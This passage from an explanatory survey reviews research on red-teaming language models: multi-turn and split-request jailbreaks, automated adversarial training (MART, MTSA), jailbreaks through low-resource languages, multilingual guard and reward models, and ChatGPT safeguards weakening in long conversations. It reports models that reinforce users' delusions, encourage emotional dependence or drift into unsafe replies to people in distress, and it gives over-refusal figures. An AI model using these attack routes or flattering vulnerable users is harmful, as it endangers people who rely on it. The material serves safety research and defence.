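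Their results also depend heavily on the judge. On a small DeepSeek model, Llama Guard counted 83.3% of the conversations as successful on the first try, while an OpenAI model counted 26.6%. Human reviewers agreed more often with Llama Guard on that model's answers, but more often with the OpenAI judge on answers from GPT-4.1-mini. A developer therefore can't assume that the judge closest to human reviewers on one model will be the best choice for others.

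Gibbs and colleagues compared the two formats more fairly. They sent each disguised request once as a single message and once in pieces, with the final piece completing the request. The content was nearly identical, and the attacker had only one real chance in either format. They labelled the answers of eight OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta models from 2024 or earlier. Single messages succeeded 21.0% of the time and split requests 24.1%.

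Individual models showed larger differences than the averages suggest. On Claude 3 Opus, 41.7% of the successful attacks worked only when split and 8.3% only as a single message. On GPT-3.5, none worked only when split, while a third worked only as a single message. GPT-3.5 also understood fewer of the split requests, so some of those attacks may have failed because it lost track of what the user wanted.

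Gibbs and colleagues ran each version only once, so these differences are uncertain. The percentages for Claude 3 Opus would fit 12 successful attacks, of which five worked only when split and one only as a single message. If either version were equally likely to be the one that worked, a result at least as uneven as five to one would occur 22% of the time. Among requests that the models understood, success rates were 28.7% for single messages and 36.1% for split ones, which is some sign of a real effect. If that effect holds, better comprehension could make split requests more dangerous.

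The split requests were scripted, so the attacker couldn't adapt to the replies as a persistent user often does. MM-ART's attacker could adapt, but it seldom succeeded after the model refused its opening message. Models refused that message in 29% of all conversations, and only 6.6% of those conversations later produced an unsafe reply. The overall rate was 54.7%, which implies a rate of about 74% in the remaining conversations.

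Refused openings were probably more blatant, which would explain part of this gap. Singhania and colleagues add that the refusal stays in the conversation and makes later attempts less likely to succeed. Earlier turns can therefore strengthen a model's resistance as well as weaken it, and an attacker might have done better with five separate attempts than with five turns in one conversation.

The models refused 49% of the opening messages from the public benchmark, which came mostly from Anthropic's 2022 attacks, and 12% of the new openings that Amazon's testers wrote. The older openings were more direct, and developers may also have trained on them or on similar prompts. A multi-turn test that starts from familiar questions could therefore make a model look safer than it is.

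### MART: four automated rounds on single prompts

If extra attempts explain most of the increase, a developer might fix it by training on many variations of single prompts, but if the dialogue itself matters, the training data must also include dialogues. Researchers have automated both approaches.

Ge, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *MART*, took the single-prompt approach at Meta. The name stands for "multi-round automatic red-teaming", but the rounds are rounds of retraining and every attack is one message. The researchers started with about 1,700 adversarial prompts written by people and used them to prepare an attacker model. Each round then has five steps:

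1. The attacker reads a prompt that worked before and writes a similar one.
2. The policy answers the new prompt.
3. Llama 2's two reward models score the answer for safety and helpfulness.
4. Prompts that drew answers with low safety scores become training data for the attacker.
5. Answers that scored well on both measures become training data for the policy.

Requiring a good helpfulness score keeps curt refusals out of the training data. One example refusal scored 0.91 for safety but only 0.27 for helpfulness, so the researchers excluded it. They kept an answer that declined to help with tax evasion and then suggested legal ways to pay less tax, because it scored well on both.

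After four rounds, the violation rate on the researchers' test prompts had fallen sharply, though the improvement was smaller in human ratings than in the reward model's scores.

| Judge | Before MART | After four rounds | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety reward model | 31.4% | 4.8% | 84.7% |
| People | 17.2% | 8.0% | 53.7% |

Before training, the reward model counted nearly twice as many violations as people did, and afterwards it counted little more than half as many. It probably misses the subtler violations that remain once a model has stopped making obvious ones, since it also found only about half as many violations as people did in answers from ChatGPT and GPT-4. The policy might instead have learned to write harmful answers that the reward model scored highly, because the reward model chose its training data, but that wouldn't explain the undercount for ChatGPT and GPT-4, which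 Meta hadn't trained.

Ge and colleagues report that, between the first and fourth rounds, helpfulness fell by 3% to 4% on their own prompts and barely changed on a public test. They stopped after the fourth round because only about 10% of the attacker's prompts still worked, which left too little new training data. They suggested that further progress would need people or other attack methods.

The policy can still have many weaknesses when the attacker's success rate is low. MART's attacker learns to imitate the topic and style of earlier prompts, so it can produce many variations on a known attack but can't discover that the policy fails in the third message of a conversation. MART leaves dialogues to future work.

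### MTSA: crediting a turn with what follows

Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *MTSA*, extended automated rounds to dialogue at the Harbin Institute of Technology. They prepared an attacker with 100 example conversations, in which it writes out a plan before each message. They then trained the attacker and the policy over three rounds, each with 600 harmful goals and 1,000 harmless prompts:

1. The attacker and the policy converse for up to five turns.
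2. At a turn where the policy's reply was harmful, the researchers obtain an alternative reply.
3. The conversation continues separately from each of the two replies.
4. A reward model scores both finished conversations for safety and helpfulness.
5. The policy learns to prefer the reply that led to the better ending, and the attacker learns to prefer messages that led to more harmful and more varied ones.

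In the first round, the policy generated the alternative replies under a prompt instructing it to be safe. Later, it generated them without that prompt.

For two replies A and B at the same point in a conversation, the loss for the policy is:

loss = [(1/η) × (change in A − change in B) − (R(A) − R(B))]²

The change in a reply is the logarithm of the ratio of its new probability to its old one. R is the reward for the finished conversation, and η sets how strongly rewards affect the policy. The loss is zero when the difference between the two changes equals η times the difference in reward.

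At the second turn, the library's reader asks about the doctor. Reply A clears the doctor, and reply B offers to discuss the setting. Neither gives away the ending, so a scorer that read only this exchange might rate them equally safe. But the conversation that continues from A ends with only the butler left and gets a reward of −2, while the one from B reveals nothing and gets +1. With η set to 1, the loss is lowest when the policy makes A about 20 times less likely relative to B than before (e⁻³ is about 0.05), so the policy learns to avoid the second-turn reply that led to the spoiler.

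Because the method judges a reply by sampled continuations, it can penalize the wrong turn. If the policy happens to reveal the murderer's name at the fourth turn, a good second reply loses credit. More samples would reduce this noise but require more computation. By the researchers' count, MTSA already uses about 20% more tokens than training on the last turn alone.

Guo and colleagues compared their method with MART on Zephyr, the 7-billion-parameter model that declined and then recovered in Zhang and colleagues' test. Lower is better in every row except the last.

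| Test | Original Zephyr | After MART | After MTSA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations with MTSA's attacker | 74.5% | 48.5% | 23.5% |
| CoSafe conversations | 41.2% | 26.8% | 18.8% |
| Single questions from BeaverTails | 24.5% | 15.5% | 11.5% |
| False refusals on XSTest | 28.3% | 25.5% | 23.1% |
| Conversation quality, out of 10 | 6.76 | 6.46 | 6.78 |

Training on single prompts clearly helped in conversations, and training on conversations also helped with single questions. MTSA's large advantage in the top row is partly because its policy had trained against earlier versions of that attacker. CoSafe is a fairer test, since neither method trained on its scripts as attacks, and the gap there is eight percentage points.

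Guo and colleagues also tested two multi-turn attack methods from other groups. After MTSA training, one method's success rate fell from 43.5% to 12.5% and the other's from 57.5% to 19.5%. This suggests that the policy learned more than how to resist one attacker. There are no corresponding figures for MART, so we can't tell how much of the improvement required training on dialogues.

Zhang and colleagues also found that training on single-turn data can make a model safer in dialogues. They collected 3,808 single questions that Zephyr had answered badly, paired the bad answers with safer ones, and added them to about 62,000 ordinary training examples. In a new five-round test, the retrained model had higher safety scores and fewer sharp drops, though its scores still declined from round to round.

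The same retraining raised false refusals on XSTest's harmless prompts from 2.8% to 16.0%. Although the new rate is nearly six times the original, Zhang and colleagues say it isn't excessive, noting that GPT-4 refused 13.2% and a large Llama 2 model 26.8%.

It is unclear whether MTSA makes a model refuse too much. The table shows false refusals falling by about five percentage points, but elsewhere Guo and colleagues write that false refusals rose by 5.62%. Their starting figure for Zephyr, 28.3%, is also about ten times the 2.8% that Zhang and colleagues measured on a test of the same name. The two groups may have counted refusals differently, but a developer would need to repeat the measurement before concluding that false refusals rose or fell.

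When Guo and colleagues ran MTSA's attacker for eight turns, the average harm score of the answers peaked at 3.49 in the third turn and fell to 2.15 by the eighth. They explain that the attacker plans for the first few turns and can't plan well over longer conversations. Another limit is that its strategies come from templates that people wrote. Resisting it is therefore weak evidence of how a policy will behave in conversations of 20 or 50 messages, or with users who aren't following a plan, such as people in distress.

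### Separate results for single prompts and conversations in 2026

Anthropic now reports how its models handle harmful requests in both single-turn and multi-turn tests. Its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published in September, compares the model with Claude Opus 5. Opus 5.5 gave harmless answers to single harmful requests slightly less often, mainly when the requests concerned illegal substances. In multi-turn tests, it did better in conversations about biological weapons but worse in those about influence operations or tracking and surveillance.

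A combined average could have hidden all of these changes. The changes also suggest that progress on one topic or in one format doesn't reliably carry over, even between successive models from the same company. Opus 5.5 rarely refused harmless requests, so the regressions are unlikely to be a side effect of a large change in how cautious it is.

Opus 5 performed about as well in conversations as its predecessor, Opus 4.8, but Anthropic noted that its replies were sometimes longer and more detailed than is desirable for reducing harm. This matters for scoring because a reply can be acceptable overall and still contain a detail that helps the user at the next turn. Safety instructions in the Claude app's system prompt improved results for both single prompts and conversations, whereas Meta's product instructions had made its assistant easier to attack.

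Single prompts are still a problem. Claude Mythos 5.1 gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models, according to Anthropic. The company has since announced Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, NDTV Profit reported in November (*Anthropic Releases Claude Fable 5.2, Mythos 5.2*, 2026). The earlier models' mixed results are a reason to test each new model with both single prompts and multi-turn conversations.

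## Non-English prompts: the Aya red-team data and later tests in other languages

The attacker model in Amazon's multi-turn test wrote in English, and software translated its messages. This kind of test can show whether a model still refuses an English speaker's harmful question when it is translated into Japanese, but it can't find the questions that only a Japanese speaker would think to ask.

For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), Aakanksha, Ahmadian and colleagues at the AI company Cohere and its research lab paid native speakers of English, Hindi, French, Spanish, Russian, Arabic, Serbian and Filipino to write harmful prompts in their own languages. The resulting Aya red-teaming dataset has 7,419 prompts in nine categories of harm, including hate speech, harassment and self-harm.

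### Global and local harms

The writers marked each prompt as global if people everywhere would recognise the harm, and as local if the harm depended on a language or culture. A prompt asking how to build a bomb is global. The guidelines give two examples of local prompts. One asks about the best way to consume cannabis, which some countries allow. In the other, a mother calls her child a "little monkey", which is affectionate in some languages but very offensive in Persian.

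About a third of the prompts are labeled local, ranging from 19% in Arabic to 49% in Filipino. The range may reflect differences between the writers as much as between the languages, since many people had gotten this label wrong, according to the guidelines.

Local prompts include two kinds of harm that developers need to handle differently. An insult that only Persian speakers recognise is a known harm by a new route, because the label scheme already covers harassment. The cannabis question is closer to a setting-specific harm, because whether an answer is harmful depends on the country's law. A scorer would need to know where the user lives, which the language often doesn't reveal. Spanish speakers, for instance, live in many countries with different laws.

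Translating English data won't supply either kind. Suppose a Welsh television version of the library's detective novel made the murderer's catchphrase a national joke. A Welsh reply quoting the catchphrase would give away the ending, but no English prompt would lead to that reply, and a labeller reading it in English translation would see nothing wrong.

Native speakers also bring their own views of what counts as harmful. One French prompt marked as a local harm is a request for ideas on how to expose police incompetence and get police funding cut. Many people would call that ordinary politics, and a model that learned to refuse it would be less useful to a French journalist or campaigner.

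### What training on each kind achieved

Aakanksha and colleagues used six of the eight languages to train Aya 23, an open model with 8 billion parameters, leaving out Serbian and Filipino. They took 50 global and 50 local prompts per language, had a language model write variations, and collected two answers to each from different models. GPT-4 chose the better answer. The final mix was about 15% safety examples and 85% general ones.

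The Aya researchers tried supervised fine-tuning on the preferred answers, and DPO, which also uses the rejected ones. On English prompts translated into the other languages, fine-tuning reduced harmful answers by 56.6%, and fine-tuning followed by DPO reduced them by 54.7%. Adding DPO gave better general answers, which beat the original model's in 71% of comparisons, versus 67% for fine-tuning alone. DPO without fine-tuning did worse on both safety and general quality.

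The researchers then varied which safety prompts went into training and tested the models on the human-written prompts. GPT-4 judged whether each answer was harmful.

| Safety prompts in training | Local harms, fine-tuning | Local harms, with DPO | Global harms, fine-tuning | Global harms, with DPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global only | 11.4% | 10.7% | 12.7% | 12.2% |
| Local only | 10.9% | 7.6% | 11.0% | 8.0% |
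| Both | 10.5% | 10.6% | 12.6% | 12.9% |

The reported reductions imply that the original model gave harmful answers to about 26% of local prompts and 36% of global ones. Training on global prompts alone therefore removed more than half of the local harms, so a developer can reduce these harms even without local data.

Training on local prompts alone worked best against global harms too, which surprised the researchers. They suggest the model learns something common to both kinds of harm. Local prompts may also be less blatant, so a model that learns to refuse them easily refuses the obvious ones. Or the model may refuse more prompts of every kind. The study's general tests covered answer quality and translation, so they might not reveal a rise in refusals of harmless questions that sound suspicious.

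A breakdown by language shows that French was a large exception to the averages. Training on global prompts alone reduced harmful answers to French local prompts by only 6%, and adding local prompts raised the reduction to 45%. In the other five languages, global prompts alone reduced harmful answers by 52% to 77%, and local prompts added between 3 and 13 percentage points. These gains are larger than the averages in the table would suggest, so the breakdown probably comes from a different training mix.

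Native speakers also judged a sample of the answers, and they found about twice as many harmful ones as GPT-4 did.

| Model | Harmful according to GPT-4 | Harmful according to native speakers |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 30.8% | 56.7% |
| Fine-tuned | 11.2% | 25.6% |
| Fine-tuned, then DPO | 14.4% | 30.5% |

GPT-4 and the annotators agreed on only 67% of the original model's answers, though Aakanksha and colleagues describe the agreement as high. The instructions could explain part of the difference. They asked whether "the presented prompt and completion" were harmful, so some annotators may have marked a safe answer as harmful because the question was. The training clearly helped according to both GPT-4's and the annotators' ratings. But GPT-4 had also chosen the preferred answers for training, so it may have approved some that a native speaker would call harmful.

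### Accidental and deliberate misuse in 2023

An earlier paper, *Multilingual Jailbreak Challenges in Large Language Models* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023), measured how much less safe models became when given the same questions in different languages. The researchers took 300 prompts from Anthropic's red-team dataset and 15 from OpenAI's report on GPT-4. Like the makers of BeaverTails, they kept only the opening of each Anthropic dialogue. Native speakers translated the 315 prompts into nine languages, and a separate group checked samples of the translations.

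The researchers, most of them at Alibaba, grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a public collection of web pages. A high-resource language makes up more than 1% of it, and a low-resource language less than 0.1%.

They tested an accidental and a deliberate case. In the accidental case, a user asks the question in their own language without trying to get around any safeguard. In the deliberate case, the user adds a published English jailbreak text that combines role-play with explicit instructions. The table shows the share of unsafe answers in the accidental case.

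| Language of the prompt | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| English | 0.63% | 0.95% |
| High-resource (Chinese, Italian, Vietnamese) | 4.34% | 3.60% |
| Medium-resource (Arabic, Korean, Thai) | 11.32% | 4.13% |
| Low-resource (Bengali, Swahili, Javanese) | 14.92% | 10.16% |

The paper's main finding is that prompts in low-resource languages are about three times as likely to produce harmful content as prompts in the three high-resource languages. Compared with English prompts, they were about 24 times as likely to do so with ChatGPT and 11 times with GPT-4, but the English rates are based on only two unsafe answers from ChatGPT and three from GPT-4.

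Bengali accounts for much of ChatGPT's unsafe rate in low-resource languages, with 28.25% of answers unsafe. The other two low-resource languages averaged about 8%, below the medium-resource average. The amount of text available in a language is therefore only a rough guide to how safe a model will be in it. A language that is scarce on the web can also have many speakers, as Bengali does, with about 285 million native speakers.

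Deliberate misuse raised the rates of unsafe answers much further, and language then mattered less. With the jailbreak text, ChatGPT gave unsafe answers to 72% of the English prompts and an average of 81% of those in other languages. GPT-4's rates were 28% and 41%. Deng and colleagues suggest that the jailbreak instructions have the most influence on the model's response. Closing only the gap between languages would leave most of these unsafe answers in place.

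An attacker can also try one language after another. Without any jailbreak text, ChatGPT gave an unsafe answer in at least one of the nine languages for 45% of the prompts, and GPT-4 did so for 27%. Part of the increase over trying a single language comes from having more attempts, as in multi-turn tests.

These rates are for models from June 2023. The gap can be much smaller now, as it was in Meta's 2026 cyberattack tests of Muse Spark.

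As a remedy, Deng and colleagues had ChatGPT produce its own safety data. They prepared 50 English examples, of which 30% were unsafe questions with safe answers and the rest were ordinary tasks. They had ChatGPT translate these into the nine languages, then fine-tuned it on all 500 examples. Unsafe answers fell from 10.2% to 4.0% in the accidental case and from 81% to 60% in the deliberate one.

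The more safety examples the training set contained, the worse the model did on general tests of reasoning and common sense. The researchers suspect that the answers in those examples were too short, since most only refused and gave a brief reason. They also tested the remedy only in the languages covered by its training data, so their results don't show whether the model would have become safer in other languages, such as Tamil.

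GPT-4 judged these answers from machine translations into English. Its judgments agreed closely with those of human raters (a kappa of 0.86), but the raters also read English translations. Both would have missed an insult that disappears in translation, which may be one reason GPT-4 matched the raters here but fell far short of native speakers in the Aya study.

### Reward models in 23 languages

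Training in another language depends on a scorer that works in that language. *M-REWARDBENCH* (Gureja, Miranda and colleagues, 2024) tested scorers in 23 languages by translating RewardBench with Google Translate. RewardBench is the ranking test on which Safe RLHF's cost model did well with dangerous requests. People removed prompts that were badly translated or made sense only in English. Each language has 736 safety items.

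Across all subjects, scorers that output a number, as Safe RLHF's cost model does, performed more than 8% worse on average than they did in English. General-purpose language models asked to compare answers performed only 3% worse. Developers often train against the first type of scorer because the reinforcement learning algorithm requires a number for every answer.

On safety alone, the ten best models lost about 6 points on average, but they varied widely.

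| Model | Change in safety accuracy, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | +2.9 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | −3.2 |
| Aya Expanse 32B | −3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | −8.5 |
| Tülu 2 13B DPO | −11.5 |
| BTRM Qwen 2 7B | −11.7 |

A 12-point loss could seriously harm training, because the policy would receive the wrong signal for many more pairs of answers. But a 3-point loss is far too small to explain the differences Deng and colleagues found between languages. If a developer's scorer resembles the better models here, those differences more likely arose because training never included prompts in the other languages.

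The benchmark can't answer this for the hardest cases. Its languages include Hebrew, Ukrainian and Persian, but none of the three low-resource languages in Deng's study. Like RewardBench, it tests how reward models rank responses but doesn't test score cut-offs, and its translated prompts contain no culture-specific harms. Gureja and colleagues add that a reward model's score on such tests may not predict how well a policy trained with that model will behave.

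Native speakers checked the preferred answers in Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish. At first they agreed with the benchmark on 80% to 87% of items. Most disagreements were on safety items where the speaker preferred a helpful but harmful answer to a refusal. The researchers treated these choices as mistakes and discussed them with the speakers. Agreement rose to between 94% and 98% after this and other corrections.

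Some of the disagreements may have arisen because the question asked annotators for a single preference, whereas Safe RLHF's crowdworkers ranked helpfulness and harmlessness separately. A developer who collects preferences in a new language with one overall question could train a reward model to favour harmful answers, even if every annotator is fluent.

### Weak language skills, missing examples and translation errors

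A model that understands a language poorly may fail to notice that a request is harmful, but it may also fail to carry out the request. When Deng and colleagues translated the jailbreak text along with the question, ChatGPT's rate of unsafe answers fell from 81% to 59%, with the largest drop in low-resource languages. They think the model no longer fully understood the instructions. Aakanksha and colleagues cite a 2024 study by Shen and others, which found that answers to malicious prompts in lower-resource languages were more often unsafe and more often irrelevant.

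Poor language skills can therefore hide a lack of safety training. If a company improves its model's Javanese without adding safety examples in Javanese, the irrelevant answers could turn into harmful ones.

The remedy in the 2023 study is good evidence that missing examples matter. It used only about 15 unsafe questions per language, far too few to teach a model a language such as Bengali, so ChatGPT must already have understood the languages fairly well and needed only a little training to refuse in them. In the same study, SeaLLM-v2, a model tuned for Southeast Asian languages, was safer in those languages than ChatGPT and GPT-4.

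Translation errors seem to explain less. Gureja and colleagues translated their benchmark twice, and reward models scored 1% to 3% higher on the better translation. That is a noticeable share of the gap for the strongest models but not for the weakest. In Deng and colleagues' test, machine-translated prompts drew unsafe answers 11.2% of the time, compared with 10.2% for human-translated prompts. An attacker therefore doesn't need to know the language, and testers can use machine translation to find many of the same failures.

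### CREST: 13 training languages for a guard meant to cover 100

Collecting safety labels in every language would be very expensive, so some developers try to label data in a few languages that will help with the rest. Bansal and Mishra (2025), in *CREST*, built a guard classifier this way at the company Repello AI. They started from XLM-R, a model trained on text in 100 languages that turns a sentence into a list of numbers. Sentences from similar languages tend to get similar numbers.

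The researchers translated Deng's prompts into all 100 languages, averaged the numbers for each language, and sorted the languages into eight groups by similarity. They picked 13 languages with plenty of data, one or two from each group, and trained the guard on a public English safety dataset translated into them. They treated Swahili, one of the 13, as high-resource, although Deng and colleagues had classed it as low-resource.

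The larger version of CREST has about 0.5 billion parameters, compared with Llama Guard 3's 8 billion. It averaged an F1 score of 86.3 on six English tests. On translations of those tests into 11 low-resource languages missing from its training, it scored between 82.6 (Icelandic) and 86.3 (Javanese). This small loss of less than 4 points suggests that a scorer can apply what it learned about harm to languages for which it had no safety labels.

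Training a guard in the language it was tested on helped surprisingly little. A guard trained only in Hindi scored 86.1 on Sindhi, a related language, while one trained in Sindhi scored 85.6. For Assamese, training in the language itself was ahead by less than a point. Choosing a related training language over an unrelated one helped in some cases. Across six Indian languages, a guard trained in Hindi scored 86.3 and one trained in Chinese scored 82.7, but on six East and Southeast Asian languages the two were less than a point apart.

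Both the training data and the tests were machine translations, so the results mostly show that CREST can recognise English harms in other languages. The scores look quite different on *Cultural Kaleidoscope*, a test whose safety labels reflect local norms.

| Guard | Translated Indian-language test | *Cultural Kaleidoscope* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 82.2 | 26.9 |
| DuoGuard | 76.3 | 76.6 |
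| PolyGuard (2.5 billion parameters) | 91.4 | 75.7 |
| CREST, smaller version | 83.7 | 69.4 |
| CREST, larger version | 84.9 | 56.8 |

The larger version of CREST scores higher than the smaller one on the translated test but almost 13 points lower on the cultural one. A company that chose between them using translated benchmarks would pick the version that does worse on the cultural test. Bansal and Mishra acknowledge the weakness and attribute it partly to their reliance on machine translation.

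High F1 scores can also mislead when a test contains only harmful prompts, because a guard that flagged everything would score 100. The larger CREST scored 90.5 on the Aya prompts, so if all of them count as unsafe, it missed about 17%. It scored only 69.8 on XSTest, which includes harmless prompts with alarming words. F1 combines false alarms and missed harmful prompts into one number, so an operator would want to know the false-alarm rate separately before using the guard to block users in 100 languages.

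CREST did well on prompts that mix languages, a form of attack that Llama 3 had handled poorly. Its larger version scored 92.5, compared with 76.9 for Llama Guard 3 and 53.1 for DuoGuard.

### mR3: a reward model for 72 languages

A policy trained in many languages needs a reward model with similar coverage. For *MR3*, Anugraha, Hung and colleagues (2025) trained general reward models on 100,000 examples in 72 languages, including safety examples from a multilingual collection. Each model takes written criteria and the answers as input, writes out its reasoning, and then gives a score. A much larger model supplied the reasoning for the training examples. The researchers kept an example only if the larger model judged it correctly in three set-ups: with everything in English, with the criteria translated, and with the reasoning in the other language too.

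On M-RewardBench, the training raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy from 84.5% to 87.6% and a 14-billion-parameter model's from 88.5% to 89.2%. These figures cover all subjects, not just safety. The gap between English and the other languages shrank from 3.5 points to 2.1 for the smaller model. For the larger model, the gap started at only 1.3 points and grew slightly because English improved more. A strong general model may therefore need little extra training to compare answers in these 23 languages.

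The results for safety alone were less even. The test, *RTP-LX*, measures how well models detect toxic text in 27 languages.

| Starting model | F1 before training | F1 after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 4 billion parameters | 84.1 | 88.2 |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 78.4 | 90.0 |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 78.4 | 90.2 |
| Qwen2.5, 14 billion | 91.3 | 90.4 |

Two of the Qwen3 models gained about 12 points, while the older Qwen2.5 started higher and lost one point. The smallest Qwen3 model also started higher than the larger ones, so newer or larger models aren't necessarily better at judging harm in other languages.

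The models judged answers best when both the criteria and their own reasoning were in English, whatever language the answers were in. Reasoning in the other language improved most with training but still did worse than reasoning in English. This makes safety work easier for developers, because they can use one set of English rules for many languages. But English reasoning could miss local harms if it loses the meaning that makes a phrase offensive. Several native speakers who reviewed the models' reasoning preferred it in their own language, and some said it fitted their culture better.

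Anugraha and colleagues also used their reward model to train a policy, which got better at general knowledge, mathematics and following instructions in many languages. They didn't test whether the policy had become safer.

### Four African languages in 2026

Researchers still disagree about how far English safety training carries over to other languages. In *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*, Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) cite two studies from 2024 and 2025 in which English preference training and reward models improved refusals in other languages. They object that this evidence relies heavily on literal translations and on languages with moderate or plentiful resources.

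In one study, researchers translated Do Not Answer, a set of questions that a model should refuse, into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. Native speakers corrected the translations, then wrote a second version of the prompts that kept the harmful intent but used local expressions and circumstances.

Instead of reading the models' answers, the researchers looked at the numbers that a model computes internally while processing a prompt. They averaged these numbers for harmful English prompts and subtracted the average for harmless ones. The difference, which they call the English refusal direction, shows how the model's internal state shifts when an English prompt is harmful. They calculated the same shift for each African language and measured how much of the English one it reproduced:

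retained share = (shift in the other language · English shift) ÷ (English shift · English shift) × 100

The dot means multiplying two lists of numbers item by item and adding the results. A language that produced exactly the English shift would score 100%, and one whose shift had nothing in common with it would score zero. For Swahili in a Llama model, the two products were 4.73 and 17.32, a ratio of 27.3%. The table shows the results for the literal translations, measured at the models' 16th layer.

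| Model | Amharic | Hausa | Swahili | Twi |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 2.1% | −0.6% | −7.4% | 3.7% |
| Llama | −7.4% | −1.6% | 27.3% | 5.8% |
| Qwen2.5 | −1.2% | 1.0% | −1.1% | 8.6% |

All the figures except Swahili in Llama are below 10%. Half are negative, meaning that a harmful prompt moved the model slightly away from the English direction. Swahili scored below zero in the other two models, so the result depends on the model as well as the language.

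Rewriting the prompts with local expressions changed these figures by at most about 3 percentage points. A literal translation had already removed most of the signal seen in English. Local wording may matter more in languages where the literal version still triggers a refusal, as it seemed to for French in the Aya study.

Oppong and colleagues conclude that multilingual safety is superficial in these languages, but their measurements support only the narrower claim that these models don't represent harmful prompts in the four languages as they do in English. A model might recognise harm in Hausa through some other internal pattern, or understand Hausa too poorly to give useful help with anything. The models also have only 7 to 8 billion parameters, and larger ones may transfer more from English.

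Hausa had some of the weakest signals in this study, yet CREST scored 83.9 on it without any Hausa in its safety training. CREST's base model, XLM-R, was trained on Hausa text before Repello AI trained it to detect harm, so it may have processed Hausa better than the chat models did. But CREST's Hausa test used machine-translated English prompts, and neither study measured how often a chat model gives harmful answers to Hausa speakers.

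## Long context and long conversations: ChatGPT's safeguards in 2025

A model's safeguards can weaken over a long conversation, even when the user writes in English and isn't trying to get around them. In *Helping people when they need it most*, a statement published on 26 August 2025 about people who turn to ChatGPT in distress, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" as a conversation grows. For example, ChatGPT might correctly point someone to a suicide hotline when they first mention intent, but many messages later give an answer that goes against its safeguards.

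At the time, OpenAI faced a lawsuit over the suicide of a teenager who had confided in ChatGPT. According to *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is “helping people when they need it most”*, the suit alleges that ChatGPT mentioned suicide 1,275 times in their conversations, about six times as often as he did.

OpenAI also said that its classifiers had sometimes failed to block harmful content, usually because they underestimated its severity. So the policy and a safety scorer had both failed, though OpenAI didn't say how often they failed in the same conversation.

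### Harm without an attacker

Self-harm was already one of the 14 categories in Safe RLHF, so ChatGPT's answer late in the hotline example is a known harm that emerged in a new way, through a long conversation. The early data had few long conversations. Anthropic's crowdworkers rarely attempted self-harm, and most of their conversations ended within four turns.

Other harms develop only as a conversation continues. Suppose a reader tells the library's model that its detective novels contain messages meant for him. The model agrees that the first coincidence is striking. Over the next few weeks it helps him find more, praises his eye for detail and keeps him company late at night. None of its replies gives away an ending, and a labeller who saw any one of them would probably mark it safe, because the same words would be harmless to someone solving a puzzle for fun. The harm comes from the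 combined effect of the replies and the reader's state of mind.

This is a setting-specific harm, and the early red-teaming rounds would have missed it at every stage. Testers were trying to provoke a bad answer, so they had no reason to write like someone who trusts the model and wants company. Four turns are also too few to act out a month of growing attachment. A cost model that scores one question and one answer can't detect a pattern across weeks, and the 14 categories don't include reinforcing a delusion or making someone emotionally dependent. *AI Psychosis* (2026) likewise warns that individually benign responses can accumulate into reinforcement, while much safety research still looks at single turns.

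Training for helpfulness may add to the problem, as it seems to with role-play. Sterna, Dudzic and colleagues (2026) note in *How LLMs Respond to Escalating Delusions* that training on human preferences can encourage a model to confirm what the user already believes. OpenAI gave the example of someone who says, after two nights without sleep, that they are invincible and can drive around the clock. The user hasn't asked for anything the model could refuse, and ChatGPT might take the claim as play and reinforce the belief by exploring it with curiosity.

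### Clinicians' labels and new categories

In September 2025, OpenAI announced in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* that it planned to send sensitive conversations to its reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering. In October it also updated ChatGPT's default model.

More than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary care doctors helped improve ChatGPT's responses, according to OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025). Some wrote ideal replies, and some rated replies from different models. OpenAI compiled guides to good and bad behaviour in each kind of conversation and used them in training and testing. It also added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to the standard tests for future models. OpenAI defines emotional reliance as signs of an exclusive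 attachment to the model at the expense of someone's relationships, well-being or obligations.

The table compares the October model with the August version of GPT-5 in the automated grading and the estimates from real use, and with the older GPT-4o in the clinicians' assessments.

| Kind of conversation | Good replies in August, automated test | Good replies in October, automated test | Drop in bad replies, clinicians | Drop in bad replies, real use |
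|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and delusions | 27% | 92% | 39% | 65% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% | 91% | 52% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% | 97% | 42% | about 80% |

OpenAI had trained its models on self-harm since early 2023, and they initially did much better in that category than in the two new ones. We would expect this gap if the missing categories had caused much of the weakness. But OpenAI chose the conversations because its existing models handled them badly, and it may have found harder ones for the new categories.

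The automated scores probably overstate the improvement. By those scores, bad replies in conversations involving psychosis, mania and delusions fell by 89%, from 73% to 8%. The clinicians found a drop of only 39%, even though their baseline was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had said was worse than the first GPT-5 in mental health emergencies. The two tests used different conversations, which may explain some of the gap. The automated graders also applied the guides that had shaped the model's training. In MART, too, the improvement was larger when measured by the reward model that selected the training data than when judged by people.

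The clinicians were also an imperfect standard, since they agreed with one another on 71% to 77% of replies.

OpenAI describes its figures for real use as estimates that may change materially. It found possible signs of psychosis or mania in about 0.01% of messages and among 0.07% of weekly users. A detector that caught every such message but also flagged one in 1,000 ordinary messages would raise about ten false alarms for each real case. A small change in the detector could therefore noticeably change the measured improvement.

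For long conversations, OpenAI built a separate test from real situations in which models were likely to fail. OpenAI estimates that its latest models stayed more than 95% reliable. The published comparison covers conversations in which users ask for instructions for self-harm or suicide, so it addresses the failure in the hotline example but not delusions that grow slowly.

The tests for the new categories also contain long conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (November 2025) explains that its offline tests typically include earlier bad replies from past models. They therefore measure whether a model can recover after a conversation has gone wrong, which Llama 3 often struggled to do. They are less informative about whether the model would have let the conversation go wrong in the first place.

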